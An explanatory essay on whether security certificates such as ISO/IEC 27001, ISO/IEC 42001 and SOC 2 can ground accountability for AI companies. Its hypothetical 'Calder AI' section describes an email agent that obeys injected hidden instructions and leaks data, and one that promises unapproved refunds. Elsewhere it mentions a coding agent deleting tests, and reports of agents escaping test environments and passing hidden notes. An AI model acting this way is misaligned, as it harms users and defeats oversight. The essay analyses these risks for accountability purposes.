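# Whether security certification standards can serve as a basis for AI accountability

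## What certification and accountability mean

Security certification gives outsiders some confidence in an organisation or product that they cannot inspect for themselves. Experts publish a set of requirements, called a standard. An independent auditor checks the organisation or product against it, and customers receive a document with the result. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now show such documents as evidence that people can trust them. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, which cover security, and ISO/IEC 42001, a newer scheme for managing AI. Anthropic lists the same three for its commercial products. People disagree about whether these documents can serve as a basis for holding AI companies to account, partly because they use the words "certified" and "accountable" loosely.

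xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, says on its developer page *Security* (2026), "We are SOC 2 Type 2 compliant". This means that an accounting firm examined some of the company's security measures over a set period. The same year, the British communications regulator Ofcom gave an update on its investigation into Grok in *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). The investigation followed widespread reports that Grok was generating sexualised deepfakes of adults and minors without their consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

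An accountant can correctly find that xAI controls who can log in to its servers even while Grok generates images that harm the people in them. Someone who finds herself in such an image will want to know who is accountable for it. The candidates include xAI, X (the social network on which Grok runs), the accounting firm, and perhaps even the institute that wrote the accountants' criteria.

### From standard to certificate

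Many of the standards that AI companies cite come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which issues those on information technology jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Committees draft the standards and national standards bodies vote on them. ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements, but it does not certify anything itself. Certification bodies, most of which are private firms, issue certificates under their own names, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*.

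Every certificate covers a defined set of systems, sites, versions and claims, called its scope. The table in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which of eight enterprise products fall under SOC 2 and two ISO standards. Six fall under all three, while ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, fall under two. The table does not include the personal versions of ChatGPT, although OpenAI describes its ISO/IEC 42001 management system as covering consumer products too. Whether "OpenAI is certified" is true therefore depends on the product and the standard.

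An accreditation body, usually the national one in the country where the certificate is issued, can examine a certifier and recognise it as competent and impartial. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over as the single international authority above the national bodies on 1 January 2026, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures page *Global ACI*. Accreditation is voluntary, and ISO adds that a certifier without it may still be reputable, so buyers have to find out for themselves. In the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), British officials warned of a "race to the bottom" that could produce certificates for clients who do not comply. They also worried that overly strict accreditation requirements would stifle new firms.

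The client pays the certifier. *Conformity assessment* (2011), an edition of ISO's rules for certifiers that has since been replaced, identifies this payment as a potential threat to impartiality. Under a clause reproduced in European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality*, a certifier should wait at least two years before certifying a management system if the client took advice on that system from a firm with ties to the certifier. Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, treats a certifier's dependence on one large client as a risk and calls for closer surveillance. These measures limit the conflict of interest, but the client still pays the certifier.

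### Three families of security assurance

ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard. Its auditors examine how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties and reviews risks to its information, rather than how a product behaves. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), which contains the current rules for certifiers, states that a certificate of this type demonstrates that the management system meets the requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's "stated policy and objectives", and works in practice. The organisation states those objectives itself. Auditors work from samples, so ISO's 2011 rules warn that no audit guarantees complete conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to the management of AI.

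SOC 2 comes from the accounting profession. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and a company chooses which apply. An accounting firm then signs an opinion on the company's claims about its controls, the measures it takes to reduce risks, such as limits on who can log in. This is attestation rather than certification, so strictly speaking nobody holds a SOC 2 "certificate".

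The reports come in two types. A Type I report contains the auditor's opinion on whether the controls are well designed as of a single date. A Type II report adds an opinion on whether they operated effectively throughout a period, and it describes the auditor's tests and their results, according to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). A well-designed control that nobody follows can therefore pass a Type I examination.

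Most companies keep these reports private, but METR, a nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, has put one online. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type I report on the platform METR uses to test AI models. The auditor, Insight Assurance, judged the controls suitably designed as of 1 August 2025, provided that they worked on that date and that Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, applied its own controls, which Insight Assurance did not examine. Insight Assurance signed the report on 16 December. The report does not cover METR's developer sandboxes. METR's managers wrote the description of the system, selected the criteria and identified the risks. All of this is normal for such a report, but a reader who sees only a "SOC 2" badge learns none of it.

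Under the AICPA's peer review programme, an outside accountant examines each enrolled firm once every three years and must include SOC 2 work in the sample if the firm does any. California makes the review a condition of renewing an accounting firm's licence, according to the Peer Review Oversight Committee's *2025 Annual Report*. But AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) cautions that a pass concerns the firm's system for controlling quality and gives no assurance about any single report. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough, because it was concerned that firms relying on compliance software were giving different clients identical reports, risk assessments and sample sizes. Reviewers who see signs of this may now compare about five files, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

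Common Criteria, the third family, certifies products. Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products* describes how a sponsor, either the developer or a third party, submits a product for evaluation by an accredited laboratory under a national scheme. The vendor first states its security claims in a document called the Security Target, and the laboratory then checks a defined version and configuration of the product against them. A certified product therefore "meets the criteria the vendor claimed, within the scope that was defined", as Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University, told Zorz (2026) in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*. The Common Criteria portal lists eighteen countries that issue certificates and eighteen more that accept them. Despite this mutual recognition, ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found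 that laboratories share a method but work in legal and business settings that vary with the national scheme.

### What accountability adds

Mark Bovens wrote in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that accountability is "one of those golden concepts that no one can be against", and for that reason he defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European public institutions in mind, but his definition is not limited to them, and later scholarship such as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* keeps the same steps.

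Bovens breaks the definition of accountability into seven elements. A certification audit includes many of them, but certification provides very few to someone harmed by a certified company's AI.

| Element | Between the company and its auditor | Between the company and a person its AI has harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and forum | The company and the auditor | No forum, apart from a complaint to the certifier |
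| Obligation | Usually one that the company takes on by choice or by contract | None that arises from the certificate |
| Explanation and justification | The company describes its controls and shows records | A badge, or a report with restricted readership |
| Conduct at issue | Controls within the scope | The harmful output, often outside the scope |
| Questions | The auditor asks them | She can put none to the company directly |
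| Judgement | Whether the controls meet the standard | No judgement on the harm |
| Consequences | Loss or refusal of the certificate, or an unfavourable opinion | No redress |

The audit is thus itself a small accountability relationship. Bovens counts auditors and chartered accountants among the forums, and he accepts that an actor may impose the obligation on itself, as in a voluntary audit. Unlike with a court, the company selects and pays the auditor, and in a SOC 2 examination it also writes the description of its system that the auditor judges.

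Bovens requires that the actor may face consequences, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. Bad publicity can be enough, even without a fine. Someone other than the forum can also impose the consequences. For example, a national audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. An auditor's findings could inform a regulator's decision in the same way, but the consequences would then come from the regulator.

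Publishing the certificate does not create accountability either. Bovens distinguishes transparency from accountability because disclosure does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise what it receives. Disclosure is also limited in practice. xAI refers customers to details of its certifications only after they sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Insight Assurance restricted its report to METR, its users and partners, and regulators with enough knowledge of the system. Neither arrangement gives access to outsiders, such as a stranger depicted in a deepfake.

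When many people contribute to an organisation's conduct, outsiders struggle to tell who did what and who should answer for it. Bovens calls this the "problem of many hands" and notes that courts often cope by treating the organisation itself as the actor. Certification adds more participants, but ISO's 2011 rules divide their responsibilities clearly. The client is responsible for conformity, and the certifier is responsible for assessing enough evidence to support its decision. ISO offers to help with complaints about false certificates but assumes no liability. Under this division, a certificate does not transfer any responsibility for the company's conduct to the certifier, and it does not settle whether anyone can make the company meet that responsibility.

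### Three claims in the word "basis"

People who call certificates a basis for AI accountability may mean that a certificate is one input for a regulator or court that already has the power to ask questions. It can help establish, for instance, which controls a company claimed to have when something went wrong. They may also mean that accountability requires certification, so that nobody could hold an uncertified company to account. Or they may mean that certification can replace accountability, so that a company with the right certificate doesn't have to answer any further questions.

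The last two claims are that certification is necessary for accountability and that it is sufficient. A necessary condition is one without which the result cannot occur, while a sufficient condition guarantees the result. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for a fire but not sufficient. If certification is necessary for accountability, no regulator can call an uncertified company to account. If it is sufficient, every certified company must answer for harm within its responsibility. One clear counterexample is enough to refute either claim. The claim that certificates are a useful input is compatible with both counterexamples, but supporting it requires evidence that regulators, courts or customers do their work better with certificates than without them.

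The claim that accountability requires security certification looks wrong if taken strictly. Ofcom draws its powers over online services from the Online Safety Act, and X has sent it a first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content. Neither the powers nor the report depends on security certification. Accountability may still require some of the security measures themselves, such as records that nobody can secretly alter, whether or not anyone has certified them. A legislature or a large customer can also make certification compulsory, as happens in some industries, but certification is then necessary for doing business rather than for accountability.

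The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) heard all these positions when it asked the public about AI accountability. According to its *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024), some respondents thought cybersecurity assurance was a poor model for AI, others thought it could already cover AI without changes, and a third group wanted to extend it. The agency concluded that AI policy could adapt and expand the existing cybersecurity mechanisms. But it called law enforcement "an essential companion to self-regulation" and wanted some accountability measures to be mandatory, in proportion to risk. In effect, NTIA accepted that certificates could contribute to accountability but not replace legal enforcement.

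### Misuse and misalignment

Much of the doubt about security certificates concerns two kinds of harm that can happen without a break-in. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, often through ordinary access, as when someone asks an image generator for a sexualised picture of a classmate. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a coding agent told to repair a program until it passes its tests might delete the tests. In both examples, every login control may have worked as it did when the auditor checked it.

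The evidence on whether certificates can cover such cases is uneven. The standards specify what an auditor must examine, but they are not evidence of how well auditors do it. Theoretical arguments can show at most where a scheme must fail or what assumptions it depends on. Experiments on auditors, scanning tools and readers of labels isolate causes, but in artificial settings. Records of certified products and firms come from real settings, but the firms that seek certificates may already differ from those that don't. Other evidence comes from reports of incidents at AI companies in 2026, statutes, court rulings, and assessments that test an AI system's behaviour as well as its security.

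## What the standards' texts cover and omit

### ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

An ISO/IEC 27001 audit concerns how a company secures its information, mainly through access control, encryption, network security and operational security, according to *ISO 42001* (2025) by Joe Sigman, a manager at the certification body Schellman. At an AI company, this information can include customers' conversations and the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up an AI model and allow anyone who copies them to run it.

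The auditor works in two stages. Stage 1 usually takes a day or two and covers the design of the management system, including its policies and documentation. In Stage 2, which takes one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff, observes processes and gathers evidence that they work. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in which the auditor checks only a sample of the controls.

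ISO/IEC 42001 audits follow the same cycle, although an AI company may change the model behind its product several times between visits. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2026) considers audits at fixed points in time "no longer sufficient" for systems that change through updates and retraining, and has published a method for automated, continuing checks.

In a SOC 2 examination, the accountant judges a company's controls in light of the commitments it has made to its customers. None of the criteria deals specifically with AI governance, as Sigman notes, but a company can add AI controls where they are relevant to a category. Two AI companies can therefore both have SOC 2 reports even if an accountant examined, say, pre-release model testing at only one of them.

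### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. India adopted it without changes, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the text. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements and have the same numbers and titles as in ISO's other management-system standards, so a company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can reuse much of its existing work.

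Clause 4 requires the company to identify the issues that affect its AI work and decide what the management system covers. Clause 5 makes top managers responsible for an AI policy and for assigning duties. Clause 7 deals with staff competence and records, clause 8 with carrying out the plans, clause 9 with internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 with correcting failures to meet the requirements.

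Clause 6, on planning, is the most relevant to harm. The company sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then assesses its AI risks, including their consequences for individuals and societies, against those criteria and chooses how to treat them. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

The company decides the content of each of these steps. The clause sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so a company can conform whether it tolerates a lot of fraud by its users or very little, as long as it sets criteria and applies them consistently. Its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which limits this freedom where the law is clear.

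The standard addresses misuse in clause 6.1.4, which requires the company to assess what a system's deployment, "intended use and foreseeable misuse" could do to individuals, groups and societies. The company must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment, but it decides whether to show the result to anyone outside. Nothing in the clause makes a bad result a reason to withhold a system. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) is a separate standard for such assessments.

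Annex A lists 38 reference controls in nine groups. The largest group, with nine controls, covers the life cycle of an AI system, from specification to event logs. Going by their wording, 25 of the 38 controls direct the company to document something, such as its data sources, its deployment plan or the expertise of its staff. Others direct it to establish a process or assign a responsibility. No control mentions a system that acts against its developers' intentions. The closest are A.6.2.4, under which the company defines how it will test a system, and A.6.2.6, under which it defines how it will monitor one.

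Companies do not have to use all 38 controls. Each company writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it includes and excludes. It may exclude a control that its own risk assessment found unnecessary. The certificate does not show these choices, so Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) advises buyers to ask for the statement, or at least for the list of exclusions. Tesseract Academy is a consultancy that sells checks of this kind.

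According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, a conforming organisation "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability". Much of the accountability in the text is internal. For example, the second group of controls aims to establish accountability "within the organization", and one of them gives staff a way to report concerns. The accompanying guidance recommends protecting staff who do so from reprisals. The standard provides less for someone depicted in a deepfake. She can report the harm to a company that has adopted control A.8.3, but the control does not require the company to answer her.

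The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* describes the standard as "light on detail" and free of prescriptive requirements. This is because ISO and IEC meant it for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. Sigman counts law firms and advertising companies among those interested in it, alongside companies that build models. A fixed limit on how often a model may give harmful answers would make little sense for a law firm that uses somebody else's chatbot. But this flexibility means that two certificates for similar products may rest on very different tolerances for risk.

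### Who holds ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and who checks the certifiers

Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM, according to Anda Bologa, a researcher writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The certificates of at least Amazon, Google and Microsoft cover only parts of their AI operations. In Bologa's view, certification gives nervous corporate customers evidence that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages AI. She points out that it does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Anthropic's Claude or that Google's Gemini is free from bias.

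Some of the demand for certification comes from large buyers. Sigman reports that Microsoft requires it from certain suppliers with high-risk uses of AI. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* reports that more than 100 organisations are working with BSI, a British certifier, towards a certificate, but not all of them have one yet. Tesseract Academy found that users of the international database of certificates cannot list them by certifier, so outsiders cannot easily count the holders.

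ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what certifiers must demonstrate to audit AI management systems competently, and accreditation bodies assess certifiers against it. ISO and IEC published it on 7 July 2025, about nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation had already begun under older, more general rules. The American body ANAB accredited Schellman on 24 September 2024, and the Dutch body RvA accredited BSI that December.

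That does not make early certificates worthless. Accreditors were already watching certifiers carry out audits and reviewing their methods and their teams' competence, as Sigman describes. But a buyer needs to know when a certifier gained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and the public record can leave this unclear. BSI announced its accreditation by UKAS, the British accreditation body, on 17 November 2025, while CEPA dates it to January 2026. In August 2026, Tesseract Academy searched all 9,278 records it had collected from UKAS's public register and found no mention of the standard. Sigman also recalls that one organisation claimed to have a certificate before the standard's final draft had come out.

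### Security standards written for AI

The two ISO standards leave most of the technical content to the company. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (EN 304 223, 2025) specifies more of it. It builds on a code of practice from the British government and on guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The British code was voluntary, and ETSI's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code".

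ETSI first issued the requirements in April 2025 as a technical specification. That version had 13 principles, divided into 72 trackable items, covering the five phases of an AI system's life, from design to disposal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI kept the 13 principles when it adopted the European standard in December 2025.

Each provision uses either "shall" for a requirement or "should" for a recommendation. Developers and operators must, for instance, design systems to withstand attacks and unexpected inputs, and limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs. Operators must also log what the system and its users do. The provisions only recommend that developers make human oversight possible and that operators analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour. Most of the provisions that concern misuse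 or the system's own conduct are recommendations.

Even the requirements leave room for judgement, because operators may weigh the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk. ETSI also warns that AI systems will remain riskier despite the controls. The standard offers little to people outside the company. The only group it defines that includes bystanders is "Affected Entities", whom developers and operators "should" support after a cybersecurity incident. ETSI defines these as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems", which is probably a drafting mistake.

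HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, is unusually direct about the limits of its AI security certificate, describing it as "Focused on a key AI risk (security), but not every AI risk". The certificate does not cover fairness, consent to the use of personal data in training, or AI safety, which HITRUST describes as "ensuring the AI system does not harm individuals". It also excludes risks from a company's own staff using AI in their work. HITRUST presents the certificate as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001 and sells a separate assessment for the wider set of risks.

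The certifier itself describes its product this way, so critics and sellers of security certificates agree on at least this point. Buyers misread a HITRUST certificate if they take it as evidence that a chatbot will not harm anyone.

### Four harms at one company

Suppose that a fictional firm, Calder AI, sells a chatbot and an agent that handles its customers' email. It has ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and a SOC 2 report, and it follows EN 304 223. Four things then go wrong:

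1. An intruder copies the model weights.
2. Someone emails a customer a message with hidden instructions, and the agent obeys them and sends the customer's private data to the attacker.
3. A paying customer uses the chatbot to write messages that trick pensioners out of their savings.
4. A customer tells the agent to draft replies to complaints, and it sends the replies and promises refunds that nobody approved.

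The table shows the main provision that applies to each harm. "Result" means the provision sets a requirement the system must meet. "Process" means it requires the firm to assess, decide or document something, but leaves the outcome to the firm.

| Harm | ISO/IEC 27001 | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Clause 6, risk assessment, leading to access and encryption controls. Process | Security and confidentiality criteria. Result, tied to the firm's own commitments | Clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3, risk assessment and treatment. Process | 5.2.1-4.2, proportionate protection for confidential weights. Result |
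| Data leaked through a manipulated prompt | Clause 6, leading to access controls. Process | Confidentiality and privacy criteria, if chosen. Result, tied to the firm's own commitments | Clause 6.1.2 and control A.6.2.4, testing. Process | 5.1.2-2, withstanding attacks. Result |
| Fraud by a customer | Nothing specific | Nothing specific, unless the firm adds its own controls | Clause 6.1.4, foreseeable misuse. Process | 5.1.4-5, telling users which uses the firm prohibits. Recommendation only |
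| Agent exceeds its instructions | Clause 6, leading to limits on the agent's access. Process | Security criteria. Result for access, tied to the firm's own commitments | Control A.6.2.6, monitoring. Process | 5.1.2-6, only necessary permissions. Result for permissions, not for behaviour |

Although ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard, it requires Calder to put each control it selects into operation and monitor whether it works. But these obligations depend on which controls the firm chose, and a competitor with the same certificate may have chosen differently.

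All four documents contain provisions relevant to the theft. An investigator could compare the protection that Calder promised with what the intruder found. The theft alone would not prove that Calder had broken EN 304 223, because the standard requires only "proportionate" protection. The data leak is similarly hard to judge, because Calder must design the agent to withstand manipulated inputs, but the provision includes no success rate or test for deciding whether it did. ETSI has a companion document on evaluating systems against the standard.

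The fraud shows how a company can conform and still leave the victims with nothing. Calder lists fraud as a foreseeable misuse, estimates its likelihood and compares the result with its own criteria. A manager accepts the remaining risk, and the auditor finds all of this in order. Control A.9.4 probably does not cover a customer's fraud. It looks stricter, since under it the company ensures that people use the AI system "according to the intended uses", but the stated aim of that group of controls is that the organisation itself uses AI responsibly. Calder may also have excluded the control.

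The paperwork would still matter if a court took up the case, because it would show that Calder had foreseen the fraud, what it had decided to do about it, and which manager had accepted the risk. Without such records, victims might have to prove all of that some other way. But the records would help Calder's victims only if someone had the power to make the company hand over the documents.

If Calder had given the agent access to a payment system for no good reason, the firm would have broken the rule on permissions. But an email agent needs permission to send email, and it can misuse that permission without exceeding it. The logs would at least help Calder find out what happened. Under control A.6.2.8, the firm keeps event logs while the system is in use, and EN 304 223 requires the operator to log system and user actions, but neither provision sets a minimum time for keeping the logs.

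### What line-by-line audits have found

Two groups of researchers have looked systematically for gaps like the missing retention period. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) asked what could still go wrong in an organisation that followed a security standard exactly. The team of six read three American standards line by line: the tax authority's rules for protecting federal tax information, the payment card industry's PCI DSS, and one of the NERC standards for the electric grid. At least three people read each standard independently, and the team dropped any issue on which they did not all agree.

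Researchers found 148 security concerns, and four outside experts compared 49 of these with their own experience. An expert rated a concern "confirmed" if they had seen the problem in practice, and "plausible" if they had not seen it but thought it could happen elsewhere.

| Standard | Controls | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Checked by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
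| Tax information (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 15 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Under the electric grid standard, operators keep event logs for 90 days, but skilled intruders can stay inside a network for years before anyone notices. An operator could therefore comply fully and have no record of how an attack began, which would matter to anyone trying to establish responsibility for it. The expert on that standard, who had helped write several NERC standards, confirmed this problem.

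Other rules made security worse. The tax rules required people to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the passwords down near their desks. PCI DSS required extra checks for companies that had certain optional safeguards, so a company could avoid the checks by not having the safeguards.

All four experts had seen auditors read standards literally, as checklists. In New York City, three auditors spent part of January and February 2018 going through the tax rules line by line, after the city's compliance team had spent about four months preparing. One could fairly object that nobody should read a standard so literally, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, insists that it never intended its compliance programmes as checklists.

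The totals are less informative than the examples. Stevens and colleagues judged the electric grid standard the strongest of the three, and it had the fewest concerns, but it is also by far the shortest. It has roughly one concern for every four controls, about the same as the tax rules, while PCI DSS has one for every eighteen. The experts confirmed 36 of 49 concerns overall, but the electric grid expert confirmed only one of nine. The researchers also prioritized the most serious concerns when choosing which to send to the experts, so the overall confirmation rate may not hold for the rest.

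The severity scores rest on judgement. The researchers rated the probability and severity of each concern, settled disagreements by discussion, and read the risk level off a matrix. They were consistent in spotting the same problems, with agreement of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but that does not show that a "high" risk leads to more or worse attacks than a "moderate" one.

The experts often saw the risks differently from the researchers. Both tax experts and the electric grid expert considered the problems less likely, while the payment card expert thought them more severe because of what breaches cost in that industry. Two experts explained that they could not imagine an organisation that did only what the standard required. New York, for example, had a system that automatically raised an alarm whenever a new device joined its network, although the tax rules did not require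 one.

New York is not unusual. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu et al., 2022) describes organisations that add their own security measures to fill gaps in compliance programmes. A careful company can therefore be more secure than the text of a standard suggests. But a certificate cannot show outsiders which companies are careful unless the auditor also checks the extra measures.

Standards bodies can also correct their texts. The PCI council was already changing the next version of its standard to cover a company's whole network, as the researchers had recommended, instead of only the part that holds card data. The tax authority, by contrast, sent only automated replies to nine attempts to report the problems.

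*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) applies much the same method to AI. Five researchers read three documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the British Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI, known as ALTAI. They found 136 concerns, 78 of them in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. Four experts reviewed a selection of the concerns, and each was kept if at least three experts agreed.

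Many of the concerns involve missing detail. The NIST framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and the ICO toolkit suggests that companies map their data flows but does not require it. These criticisms are reasonable if a company treats the documents as security standards, but the NIST framework has no official certificate, and the ICO and the Commission wrote theirs mainly to protect people's rights and promote trustworthy AI. The study acknowledges this and directs its criticism at organisations that rely on the documents for security.

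The study's scores look more precise than they are. The researchers rated each concern from 1 to 5 for probability and from 1 to 4 for severity, then multiplied the two. The average scores, out of a possible 20, range from 9.21 for ALTAI to 10.54 for NIST. These scores rest on judgements that the researchers acknowledge are subjective and may be biased.

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* reports that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks "unaddressed", compared with 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO toolkit. The paper defines these percentages as the share of concerns that the researchers rated high or extremely high, so they do not measure whether any organisation had dealt with the risks. Its detailed counts give different shares, between 61% and 63% for each document (49 of 78 for NIST, 17 of 28 for ALTAI and 19 of 30 for the ICO). Elsewhere, the paper puts the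 NIST figure at 56.41%. These inconsistent figures do not support a ranking of the three documents.

Neither group of researchers audited ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001, so their defect counts cannot be applied to the certificates that AI companies display, but these standards can be checked for the same kinds of defect. Stevens and colleagues criticised the tax rules for requiring a review after any "significant change" without defining one, which let reviewers dismiss any change as insignificant. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new risk assessment "when significant changes are proposed or occur", and the clause does not define them either. A company that gives its chatbot the power to send email has to decide for itself whether that change is significant.

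## The argument that accountability needs security first

An electric utility that has already deleted its event logs may be unable to show who was responsible for a break-in. The same reasoning supports a general argument that AI companies must be secure before anyone can hold them to account:

1. To hold a developer to account for what its model did, a regulator or court needs records that it can trust.
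2. It also needs to know which model ran, including the version and the safeguards in force.
3. The developer must still control the model, or it cannot correct or withdraw the model when a court or regulator orders it to.
4. A security breach can destroy any of these conditions.
5. Accountability therefore requires security good enough to prevent such breaches.

### What a breach can destroy

Suppose a customer disputes the refunds that Calder AI's email agent promised without approval. Calder could normally check its logs to see whether the customer had asked for drafts or told the agent to send them. If an intruder has altered the logs, neither Calder nor the customer can prove their version of events, and a single false entry gives both a reason to doubt the rest.

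Calder itself may have the strongest motive to alter the logs. Protection against hackers does little to prevent this, because the firm's administrators have legitimate access. Trustworthy records therefore need protection from the company that keeps them, such as copies held by an independent party.

AI agents may also evade the people who monitor them. In October 2026, three US government bodies advised developers to search their test environments for hidden ways agents could leave notes and work together in secret (Johnson 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). That summer, models from several developers had escaped from such environments. Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened, and nobody can ask a company to explain an escape that left no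 record.

An intruder could also tamper with the model itself, for example by retraining Calder's chatbot to recommend a fraudulent investment whenever a user mentions retirement. Calder's earlier test results would then no longer describe the running model. Calder could honestly deny that the model it built does this, but a less honest company could blame an imaginary hacker for its own mistakes. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs a trusted reference copy to compare with the running model.

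A developer loses control of a model when someone steals its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of producing about 750 words with a trained model at less than half a cent. A thief can therefore use the model cheaply, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A court could still penalise the developer for protecting the weights badly, but it could not make the developer switch off the stolen copy.

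A company can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, which relies on the answers that a model gives its users.

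### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments a common scale for rating how well a company protects its model weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels based on which attackers each level should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures that first appear at this level |
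|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | A log of who accesses sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Logs of all sensitive interactions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Frequent comparison of systems with a trusted baseline |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware protection for monitoring logs |
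| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Extreme isolation of the stored weights |

Hardware protection for logs appears only at SL4, so a skilled intruder could still rewrite the record of a break-in at a company that had reached SL3. These logs record access to the weights rather than customers' conversations, and RAND deliberately left out tampering with models and misuse of ordinary access. The levels are therefore most relevant to the premise about control.

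RAND described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They list existing standards as single items among many. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a set of American rules for protecting sensitive government information, and SL4 includes FedRAMP High, a demanding American standard for cloud services. A company could therefore comply with either standard and still not meet the level that includes it.

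The levels are based on expert judgement, since nobody had tested whether a company at SL3 can stop a crime syndicate. RAND's interviewees sometimes disagreed significantly, and the researchers expected to correct the benchmarks over time. RAND has since extended the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

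### The levels that developers have reached

Two people told the Financial Times, for an article of 4 December 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report. Faisal (2026) summarises the article and the response in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers*.

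Anthropic had already conceded part of the point in an August risk report, where it wrote that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond, and that no frontier developer met the necessary bar. It excluded sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown software flaws, from the scope of its safeguards. People can therefore dispute whether Anthropic meets every SL3 requirement, but the company and its critics agree that a capable state might succeed in stealing its weights.

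OpenAI has been less specific. Before releasing a model that it thought might reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, it announced that it had scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls. Readers cannot tell from the announcement which attackers OpenAI could keep out.

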